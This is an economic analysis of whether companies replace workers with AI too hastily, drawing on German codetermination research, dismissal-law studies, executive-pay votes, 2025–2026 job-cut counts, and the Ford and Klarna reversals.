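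β is workers' bargaining power, between 0 and 1. Suppose that a machine costs $60,000 and brings in $100,000 with one worker running it, and that β is 0.5.

| Share of the machine's cost lost if work stops | Wage | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Half | $35,000 | $5,000 |
| All | $50,000 | −$10,000 |

In the last case, the owners would not buy the machine. A robot that needs no operator avoids the problem, so giving workers more power could lead owners to spend less on machines that workers use and more on machines that replace them.

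A change in German law made it possible to test the objection. From August 1994, new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees no longer had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, while older corporations still did. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies incorporated before and after the change. To check whether a company's age explained any difference, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

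Having workers on the board did not raise wages or employees' share of the profits. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarizes an early version of the study, reports that companies with worker representatives owned 40% to 50% more long-term capital. The abstract of a later version makes a weaker claim, that shared governance "if anything, increases capital formation". The early version also found less outsourcing, and a brief for the Cato Institute reports no evidence of lower revenue or employment.

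The hold-up objection therefore fails in this case, and a board with a longer horizon might buy more long-lived assets, as these firms did. But capital per worker also rose, and some of that capital may have been automation. The study shows that worker directors did not discourage investment, but it does not show that they protected human judgment.

Codetermination in general appears to have small effects. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed the evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found zero or small positive effects on workers and firms, though moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability remain possible. They also studied national reforms from the 1960s to the 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy. One of their explanations is that the laws give workers little authority. Another is that countries with such laws already had a lot of informal consultation.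 Employees with a third of the seats on an insurer's board can explain what the company would lose by dismissing its assessors. That might change the decision if the other directors had overlooked the loss, but the employees could not outvote them if they understood it and wanted the savings anyway.

### Works councils and AI

A German works council is a committee elected by a workplace's staff. Councils have legal rights to be consulted on technology, the organization of work and training, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*. They also have binding authority over AI that can monitor people's performance or behavior. CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) describes this authority to employers as a veto. Because the veto concerns monitoring, a council could not use it directly to stop an insurer from replacing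 its assessors. The council could still use the veto to bargain, since a system that records how assessors respond to its recommendations would probably count as monitoring them.

The best evidence on how works councils affect automation is about robots. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) found that when German plants introduced robots, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if the plant had a works council. Plants with councils also provided more training and were more productive afterwards. One would expect these results if councils prevented short-sighted dismissals, but plants with councils may have been better managed to begin with.

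However, councils made the most difference where firms could easily replace their workers. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025) explains that when labor is scarce and replacing people is expensive, existing workers become more valuable to the firm, so it has its own reasons to keep them. Managers apparently consider replacement costs when they can see them, which supports the view that firms weigh the future well enough. But a manager who can see that welders are hard to find may still not know what the firm would lose if a particular assessor left.

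Worker representatives do not seem to keep new technology out. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that, in a sample of more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives used robots and other advanced tools more. An earlier version, summarized in GLO's *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also found more training and no evidence of job losses. The data cover one point in time, so they cannot show whether representatives encourage new technology or tend to exist at workplaces that would have adopted it anyway.

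*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of managers at 440 German companies and works council members at 233 of them. Managers who had seen productivity gains from AI said how their companies used those gains, and could give more than one answer.

| Use of the productivity gains | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
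| Less overtime | 70% |
| More demanding jobs | 68% |
| Lower work intensity | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

Companies were twice as likely to use the gains to improve quality as to cut staff. About a third of managers reported some job losses from AI, but none reported massive ones. The survey cannot show that works councils were responsible, because every company in it had one. It also relies on managers' accounts of what they did with the time saved.

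Many of the councils had little influence. Only 53% took part in introducing new technology and 35% in planning it, the stage when a company decides which tasks to hand over. About half had done nothing to build their own knowledge of AI, and only 17% had used their right to hire an outside expert at the company's expense. Their position may be improving, since 31 companies had a specific agreement on AI in 2025, compared with four in a slightly smaller sample the year before.

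Companies can also avoid scrutiny. *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?* (2026), a study of German personnel departments, reports that the AI in a product may be played down so that it attracts less attention from employee representatives. In the Weizenbaum survey, 28% of works council members said they disagreed with management over what counts as AI. Many workplaces have no council, and *The Demise of Works Councils in Germany* (Kohaut and Schnabel, 2024) found that the share of private workplaces with one fell substantially between 2007 and 2022.

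Nobody has published a good comparison of how firms with and without works councils use generative AI. The Oxford Internet Institute describes the influence of worker voice on AI as "largely unstudied" and is combining company records with new employer surveys in a project that runs until September 2028. Researchers could also study the 1994 reform again, because the older corporations still have to reserve board seats for workers.

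### When dismissal costs more

Suppose the invented insurer saves its $4 million a year by dismissing 40 assessors. The plan is worth $10.3 million to the manager who leaves after year 3, so a law would have to add about $258,000 to the cost of each dismissal to deter her. That is more than two and a half years of the wages saved, and it would also block many replacements that benefit the owners. A manager trying to meet this quarter's earnings target is much easier to deter. The insurer saves only $1 million a quarter, so a cost of $25,000 per dismissal would cancel the quarter's gain, unless analysts ignore severance.

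A legal cost of this kind does not depend on what the dismissed person knows, so it protects an assessor with nothing to do as much as the only one who understands the old policies. It also makes hiring riskier. A study of companies in OECD countries, described in the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), finds that stricter job protection makes employment steadier when sales rise and fall, but lowers overall employment.

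TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD, argues that people who feel secure in their jobs stay longer, which encourages investment in skills that are useful only inside one firm. High staff turnover may hinder technologies that depend on experience and tacit knowledge. TUAC has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning is consistent with Becker's account of who pays for training.

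Job protection can also speed up automation. US employers can generally dismiss workers at any time, but between 1973 and 1995 courts in some states adopted a "good faith" exception that exposed firms to lawsuits if they dismissed people without just cause. Bena, Ortiz-Molina and Simintzi (2019), in *Shielding Firm Value*, used the wording of patents to separate new production methods from other inventions. In the states that adopted the exception, firms' inventions of new production methods rose by 6.1% to 8.9% relative to firms elsewhere, while other inventions hardly changed.

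The increase took four years to become clear and was larger in industries where labor made up more of the costs. Firms that were already good at inventing then employed fewer people, used more capital per worker and maintained their profits, while less inventive firms did much worse. The evidence that the legal changes caused these effects is fairly strong, because judges made them case by case and firms in the affected states had not been following a different trend beforehand. Bena and colleagues warn that protecting workers could accelerate automation and displace them permanently.

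In *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, Manera and Uccioli (2024) found similar evidence from five European countries, including Germany and Italy, that made it much easier to hire people on temporary contracts. The share of innovative manufacturers that changed only their production methods fell by ten percentage points, and the share introducing new products rose by the same amount. Firms that could adjust their workforce more freely had less reason to look for production methods that relied less on workers.

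Comparisons between countries give conflicting results for robots. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, studied 19 countries from 2006 to 2016 and found fewer robots where dismissal laws were strict. Presidente studied 53 countries from 1993 to 2013 and found more robots where institutions favored workers. But Presidente's measures include union membership and constitutional protection of labor rights, which give workers power to bargain over pay, whereas a dismissal law mainly makes it expensive to change the workforce.

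Both studies report a result that fits the hold-up theory, in which owners automate to escape workers' bargaining power. Traverso and colleagues found that strict laws went with relatively more robots in industries that use a lot of capital. The link Presidente found was strongest in industries where firms cannot recover much of their investment, such as car making. Neither study can establish cause and effect.

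The evidence so far suggests that strict hiring and firing rules slow AI adoption. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. In industries where workers change jobs often, they found less use of AI where these rules were strict. The European Commission's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) reports a similar link across OECD countries, mainly among large established firms. The link was weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganizing its staff.

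These findings do not necessarily contradict the American ones. A firm may put off AI because reorganizing is expensive, then spend several years finding ways to need fewer people. But the studies of AI measure whether firms use it, not whether it replaces anyone. They would show lower AI use whether a law discouraged an insurer from giving its assessors an AI assistant or from replacing them with AI.

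Chinese courts have ruled that replacement by AI is not by itself a ground for dismissal, The Next Web reports, whereas nearly every US state allows such dismissals. A rule like this keeps the assessor and her knowledge in the firm, at least until she chooses to leave, but it does not require the firm to train a successor.

Whatever their effects on automation, dismissal laws reveal little about managers' horizons. A patient owner would also respond to a higher cost of dismissal.

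### Pay that rewards later results

Changes to executive pay are a more direct test. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a long-term orientation create value?*, studied votes on shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies where a proposal narrowly passed with companies where one narrowly failed, because chance largely decides close votes.

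On the day of the meeting, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14% better than shares in those that narrowly rejected one. Profits at the companies that passed one dipped slightly in the first year and rose after about two years. These companies also invested more in research, employee relations and the environment. These results strongly support the first half of the short-horizon explanation, that managers look less far ahead than owners would like.

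Flammer and Bansal's result seems to conflict with Terry's finding that short-term pressure slightly raises firms' value. But Terry's estimate is an average for all listed firms, while Flammer and Bansal studied companies where about half of the votes favored longer-term pay. Those companies may have been unusually short-sighted.

These votes don't test the second half of the explanation, that such managers replace too many people with AI. Firms that spend more on employee relations might be keeping experienced staff, or they might be giving better benefits to fewer people.

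Long-term pay would also have to cover enough years. In the insurer example, the errors begin in year 4, but a manager whose bonus depended on each year's profit for eight years would still approve the plan.

| Last year that counts towards the bonus | Value of the plan at 8% |
|---|---|
| Year 3 | +$10.3m |
| Year 5 | +$6.1m |
| Year 8 | +$0.8m |
| Year 9 | −$0.7m |
| Year 10 | −$2.1m |

Shares could expose a manager to the losses sooner. If investors recognized the problem when the errors appeared in year 4, the share price would fall to reflect all future losses. A manager who could not sell until year 5 would then bear her part of the full $2.1 million loss. But if investors blamed the first errors on bad luck, she could still sell at too high a price.

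### Whether patient owners would automate less

Family firms are the most common example of patient ownership. Masset, Weisskopf and Xing (2020) found that they cut staff less than other companies, especially when the family had more voting control or helped to run the business. This implies that competition left firms some choice about cutting staff. But the study covers job cuts in general, few of which may have involved automation.

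Patience may not be the reason either. Masset and colleagues found that firms also cut fewer jobs when they were closely identified with the family or had more reason to worry about their reputation. A family that keeps idle staff to protect its name may be knowingly accepting lower profits. That choice is consistent with what the owners value, but it does not show that keeping staff is more profitable in the long run.

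Patient owners also differ in how they treat AI. *AI Adoption in Family Firms* concludes that family members who manage the firm may help AI adoption, while family owners who leave management to others may impede it. This difference suggests that long horizons are not the only influence on these choices.

Some companies belong to a foundation that rarely sells, and others issue loyalty shares, which give extra votes or dividends to shareholders who have held them for several years. Both arrangements favor patient owners. In the insurer example, however, the owners were already patient enough to reject the plan. The problem was that the manager would leave after three years. Patient owners would prevent the replacement only if they also supervised her more closely or changed her pay.

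If the competition explanation is right, patient owners would not reduce automation. In the seven-firm example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, each firm would automate 65% of its jobs, instead of the 35% the firms would jointly prefer, even if all seven belonged to families who planned to keep them for a century.

A dismissal law can limit excessive automation even when patient owners don't, because it binds every domestic firm at once, much as an automation tax would. If each firm had to pay $30,000 to every worker it replaced, and workers spent half of this money on the industry's products, the firms would automate about 37% of their jobs, close to the share that would be best for them collectively. However, foreign competitors would not have to pay, and the American patent evidence suggests that some firms would find cheaper ways to automate after a few years.

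## What the AI job cuts of 2025 and 2026 show

US employers announced 529,914 job cuts from January to August 2026 and named AI as the reason for 116,175 of them, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). Challenger, which sells companies job-search help for the employees they lay off, has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. By the end of November, employers had attributed 142,393 of 692,510 announced cuts to AI, or 21%. The number attributed to AI was 160% higher than in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

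The AI cuts come to less than 0.1% of the economy's approximately 160 million jobs. Announced cuts of all kinds fell by 41% over the same period, mostly because the federal government had cut so many jobs in 2025. Outside government, they fell by 15% through August.

The monthly figures also jump around too much to track what AI can do.

| Month of 2026 | Job cuts attributed to AI | Share of all cuts announced |
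|---|---|---|
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 3,961 | 9% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

A few large announcements probably explain most of the swings. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI among the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the industry's highest total since at least 2012, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Challenger records the full number when a company announces it, even if the cuts will be spread over several years. November's total may therefore include many workers who will still have their jobs in 2029.

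### Why the stated reason can mislead

Challenger counts the reasons employers give, and employers can choose a flattering one. Critics call it AI-washing when a company credits AI with cuts it would have made anyway. Suppose a software company cuts 1,000 jobs. It hired 500 of the workers in a boom and no longer needs them, it cuts another 400 to help pay for data centers, and AI has taken over the work of the last 100. If the company names AI in its announcement, Challenger may attribute all 1,000 cuts to AI, although AI replaced only 100 people.

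Over-hiring is a plausible cause of many cuts in technology, where companies had recruited heavily while borrowing was cheap. The industry announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons through November, more than any other industry.

Moving money from wages to AI equipment can also raise reported profit without AI doing anyone's job. Suppose a company dismisses staff who cost $100 million a year and spends the same amount each year on equipment that lasts five years. Its cash spending is unchanged, but it spreads the cost of each purchase over five years. In the first year it therefore reports only $20 million of the new spending as an expense, and profit before tax and severance rises by $80 million. The gain shrinks by $20 million a year and disappears in the fifth. A manager who leaves after three years would report higher profits in every one of them. Such cuts could be short-termist even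 though they don't replace human judgment with AI.

Part of the 160% rise may come from companies naming AI more openly. When a company blames new technology for cuts and only hints at AI, Challenger files them under "technological update (possibly AI)". It put 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025 but 12 in the first eight months of 2026. If all the 2025 cuts in that category had come before December and belonged in the AI count, the rise through November would be about 90%. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

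Two cases from July show that it is hard to tell from the AI label on job cuts who now makes the decisions. The payments company Visa said it would cut 7% of its staff to become more efficient and expected AI to change how people there work, so Challenger counted the cuts as AI. Montefiore, a New York hospital system, eliminated the posts of 12 utilization review nurses, who checked whether treatment was medically necessary, after it adopted software from a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said AI had replaced them. Hospital leaders called that description "misleading", and Challenger left the 12 out of its AI total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). If the union is right, the nurses' case is a clear example of AI replacing human judgment, while Visa did not identify any decisions that AI would take over from people.

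The Montefiore dispute also shows that employers can have reasons to play down AI's role. Under its new union contract, the hospital would have to meet with union leaders if AI had replaced workers. The count can therefore be too low as well as too high. It also leaves out jobs that firms never fill, although the payroll data on young workers suggest that any effect of AI is strongest in hiring.

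### Whether investors reward the announcement

Andy Challenger says that blaming job cuts on AI can win over investors while putting off current and future employees. If so, a manager who cares about today's share price would have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, much as the managers in Stein's model inflate earnings.

There is little evidence for such a reward. CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* mentions the shoe company Allbirds, whose shares rose by about 600% after it announced a move into AI. But Allbirds was changing its business, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors respond to layoffs. In the older study of buybacks by Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, investors reacted slightly less favorably to firms that had cut jobs or investment in the same quarter.

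A fair test would compare the share prices of companies that blamed AI for their job cuts with those of similar companies that cut as many jobs but gave another reason. Even if investors clearly paid more for the companies that blamed AI, they might be correctly expecting larger savings from it. The higher price would look like a reward for short-termism only if those companies' later profits fell short of expectations.

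### Whether AI is productive enough to explain the cuts

Skeptics also point to weak results. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that labor data do not support employers' claims. The survey of financial executives by Salomé Baslandze of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and her colleagues implied a gain in output per worker of only about 0.6% in 2025.

A small average gain does not prove that the AI cuts are a pretense, however. In an economy of 160 million workers, 0.6% is roughly the work of a million people, about seven times the number of job cuts that employers have attributed to AI in 2026. AI could therefore be productive enough to explain all of them. But the average does not show whether the firms that cut jobs are the ones that gained. If the gains came mostly at firms that kept their staff, the firms that dismissed people may have done so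 in the hope of gains they had not yet made.

### What happened at Ford

In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the company had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with quality problems that had cost it billions. Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said in a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews, *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, that the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. The veterans now run mandatory meetings to find faults before a part reaches the factory, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

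The more careful reports do not support the Tom's Guide headline *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Charles Poon, Ford's vice president in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, said that many experienced employees had left before anyone passed their knowledge on to the AI systems, according to Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars*. Stan (2026) points out in *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* that Poon was vague about why they had left. In *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Rosenholtz says only that Ford "may have" let some of them go in favor of AI.

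Many of the 350 were former Ford employees, according to Bloomberg, but others came from suppliers. Ford told Rosenholtz's publication, Motor1, that it had added them "through internal promotions or new talent", which leaves out rehiring. Ford (2026) puts the number hired into vehicle engineering at roughly 300 and doesn't mention dismissals. No published evidence shows that Ford dismissed any of the 350 to replace them with AI. The former employees may have retired, resigned or lost their jobs in ordinary cost-cutting, and a count of AI job cuts would not include those departures.

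Ford's case is therefore better evidence about institutional knowledge than about layoffs. The company lost people whose knowledge was largely unwritten, then relied on automated systems that lacked it. Poon said that Ford "didn't pay as much attention as we should have" to its most experienced engineers.

The savings are real but hard to measure. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, spoke of "hundreds and hundreds of millions of dollars" in lower warranty and recall costs, but he was describing the whole quality effort, not just the engineers' part in it. Reports disagree about what a figure of $1 billion refers to. Bloomberg describes it as the warranty and materials costs Ford expects this year, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, describes it both as an expected cost and as a hoped-for saving. It is more likely to be a saving, since Rogelberg also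 reports that recalls alone were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. In October, Whiston (2026), writing from outside the company in *Ford Earnings*, judged that Ford was doing a good job on the warranty costs it can control.

If each of the 350 veterans costs Ford $200,000 a year, together they cost $70 million. If the company is saving $300 million a year, they would need to account for only about a quarter of that to be worth their pay.

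Measures of Ford's quality conflict. In 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in a JD Power survey of the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier. Its recalls, which can come years after a car is built, look much worse. Ford had issued a record 152 recalls in 2025 by late December, according to Wehner and Genovese (2025), in *Ford shatters decade-old recall record with 152 safety alerts issued this year*. By July 28, 2026, it had issued 61 more, a pace of about 107 for the year, but those 61 already covered 13.5 million vehicles, just over half of all those recalled in the United States, according to Carscoops' *Ford Hit 13.5 Million Recalls This Year* (2026).

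Galhotra describes recalls as a lagging indicator and expects them to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones. This is reasonable, but some recalls concern recent mistakes. One in July covered almost 80,000 SUVs with driver's seats that can recline on their own. Ford built them between November 2025 and June 2026, well after it began hiring the veterans, with a motor from a new supplier.

Ford also brought engineering, manufacturing and purchasing under one executive in 2023, involved suppliers earlier in design and tested its software far more. It replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in these departments after a disastrous truck launch that year, according to Carscoops' *Ford Fired Two-Thirds Of The Bosses*. Any of these changes could have improved quality without the 350 engineers, so the case can't show how much their knowledge contributed.

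Ford's executives say the company made a mistake. But few executives would tell reporters that they had knowingly let quality slip to meet a cost target, so their explanation of a reversal deserves the same caution as an employer's explanation of a job cut. Their later actions are stronger evidence. Farley says that Ford slowed production and delayed launches, which hurts current results, to avoid passing faults on to customers. He was chief executive both before and after the change, so a short horizon alone does not explain why the company had neglected quality earlier.

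### Klarna and the work that AI kept

Klarna reversed course more quickly. In early 2024 it said that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, but in the spring of 2025 the company began recruiting people for this work again. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, its chief executive and co-founder, admitted that it had given too much weight to cost. A founder with a large stake has more reason than most managers to care about later years, so misjudgment is a more likely explanation than short-termism. But Klarna was also preparing to go public, and it listed in New York in September 2025. Companies benefit from looking efficient before a listing, so pressure for quick results may have encouraged the mistake.

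Klarna only partly reversed course. It kept the chatbot for routine questions and wanted people available for customers who needed more help. Replacement appears to have held up for the routine questions. This is to be expected in customer service, where unhappy customers complain at once and the company can adjust the division of work within weeks.

Ford also kept using automated inspection. More than 1,000 AI cameras at 33 plants check hoses and electrical connections, making millions of inspections. Ford also runs more than 100,000 automated tests on its software. The cameras have lasted in a job with clear right answers, where a worker on the line can correct a fault immediately. Ford describes them as an extra set of eyes for its operators, so they are closer to assisting workers than to replacing them. Neither company's experience shows that AI can take over work such as settling disputes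 about old insurance policies, where errors take years to appear.

### How common rehiring is

Surveys suggest that reversals are widespread, but the companies that publish them have a commercial interest in the results. SHL, which sells hiring tests to employers, surveyed 2,036 employed adults in October 2026. Among the US respondents, 19% said they had been replaced and later asked back. Robert Half, a staffing company that earns fees when employers fill posts, has also published figures on rehiring.

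The SHL figure is too high to be an accurate measure of AI layoffs. It would mean that about 30 million Americans, 19% of workers, had lost a job to AI and been asked back. Employers have attributed 214,218 announced cuts to AI since 2023, and even if they hid most of their AI cuts, that would not explain the gap. Respondents may have counted a reorganization, a changed role or a dismissal that had little to do with AI.

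The sample also leaves out anyone who was still unemployed, so a person who lost her job to AI and never heard from the company again could appear only if she had found other work. This is another reason the survey cannot show what share of replacements firms regret. To estimate that share, researchers would need to start with a list of companies that had replaced people with AI and follow all of them, including those that were satisfied.

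### Which explanation fits best

Misjudgment accounts for reversals better than the other three explanations compared earlier, because the losses would not have surprised a manager who had knowingly accepted them. Klarna's case fits this explanation well, and Ford's fits it fairly well.

But quick reversals are also the easiest failures to see. Suppose 100 companies replace people with AI, and 60 are right to do so. Another 10 find within a year that the AI can't do the work, and the other 30 start to suffer in the fourth year because nobody left on staff can recognize its errors. After two years, an observer would see only the 10 quick failures and might conclude that firms go wrong mainly by overrating AI, even though three times as many slow failures were still to come.

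Most AI job cuts are too recent for losses that build slowly to have appeared. Of the cuts announced since 2023, 92% date from 2025 or 2026, and two thirds from 2026 alone. The lack of reports about firms crippled by lost knowledge is therefore weak evidence that firms weighed the future well.

If short horizons explain the cuts, the companies that cut most should also be those whose managers are about to leave or that are about to miss earnings targets. Challenger's totals cannot be used to test this because they do not link job cuts to a firm's earnings or to the tenure of the executive who ordered them. The spread of AI cuts in November to insurers and consumer products companies is consistent with Stein's model, in which established firms with steady profits have the most to gain from inflating current earnings. But the cuts could have spread in the same way if AI had simply become good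 enough to do the work at these companies.

Procter & Gamble's plan looks less short-sighted than a sudden layoff. Cuts that run to 2030 do little for the next quarter's results, and a company that makes them in stages can stop if the early ones go badly. But investors may reward the whole plan immediately, long before anyone knows whether it works.

There is little sign so far of the destructive competition that Falk and Tsoukalas describe, because the AI cuts are still too few to reduce customers' spending noticeably. Rivalry could already be causing cuts on a smaller scale, if insurers are cutting staff because other insurers are. The job-cut figures do not show whether companies are reacting to each other or have separately reached the same sound conclusion in the same month.

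If the cuts were sound business, profits at the companies that made them should rise and stay higher. Some insurers, including Allstate, cited AI as a factor in their cuts. Insurers announced 5,711 job cuts in November, more than in any other month on record, including during the 2008 financial crisis. If any of these insurers follows the same course as the hypothetical insurer, its costly errors would begin around 2030.
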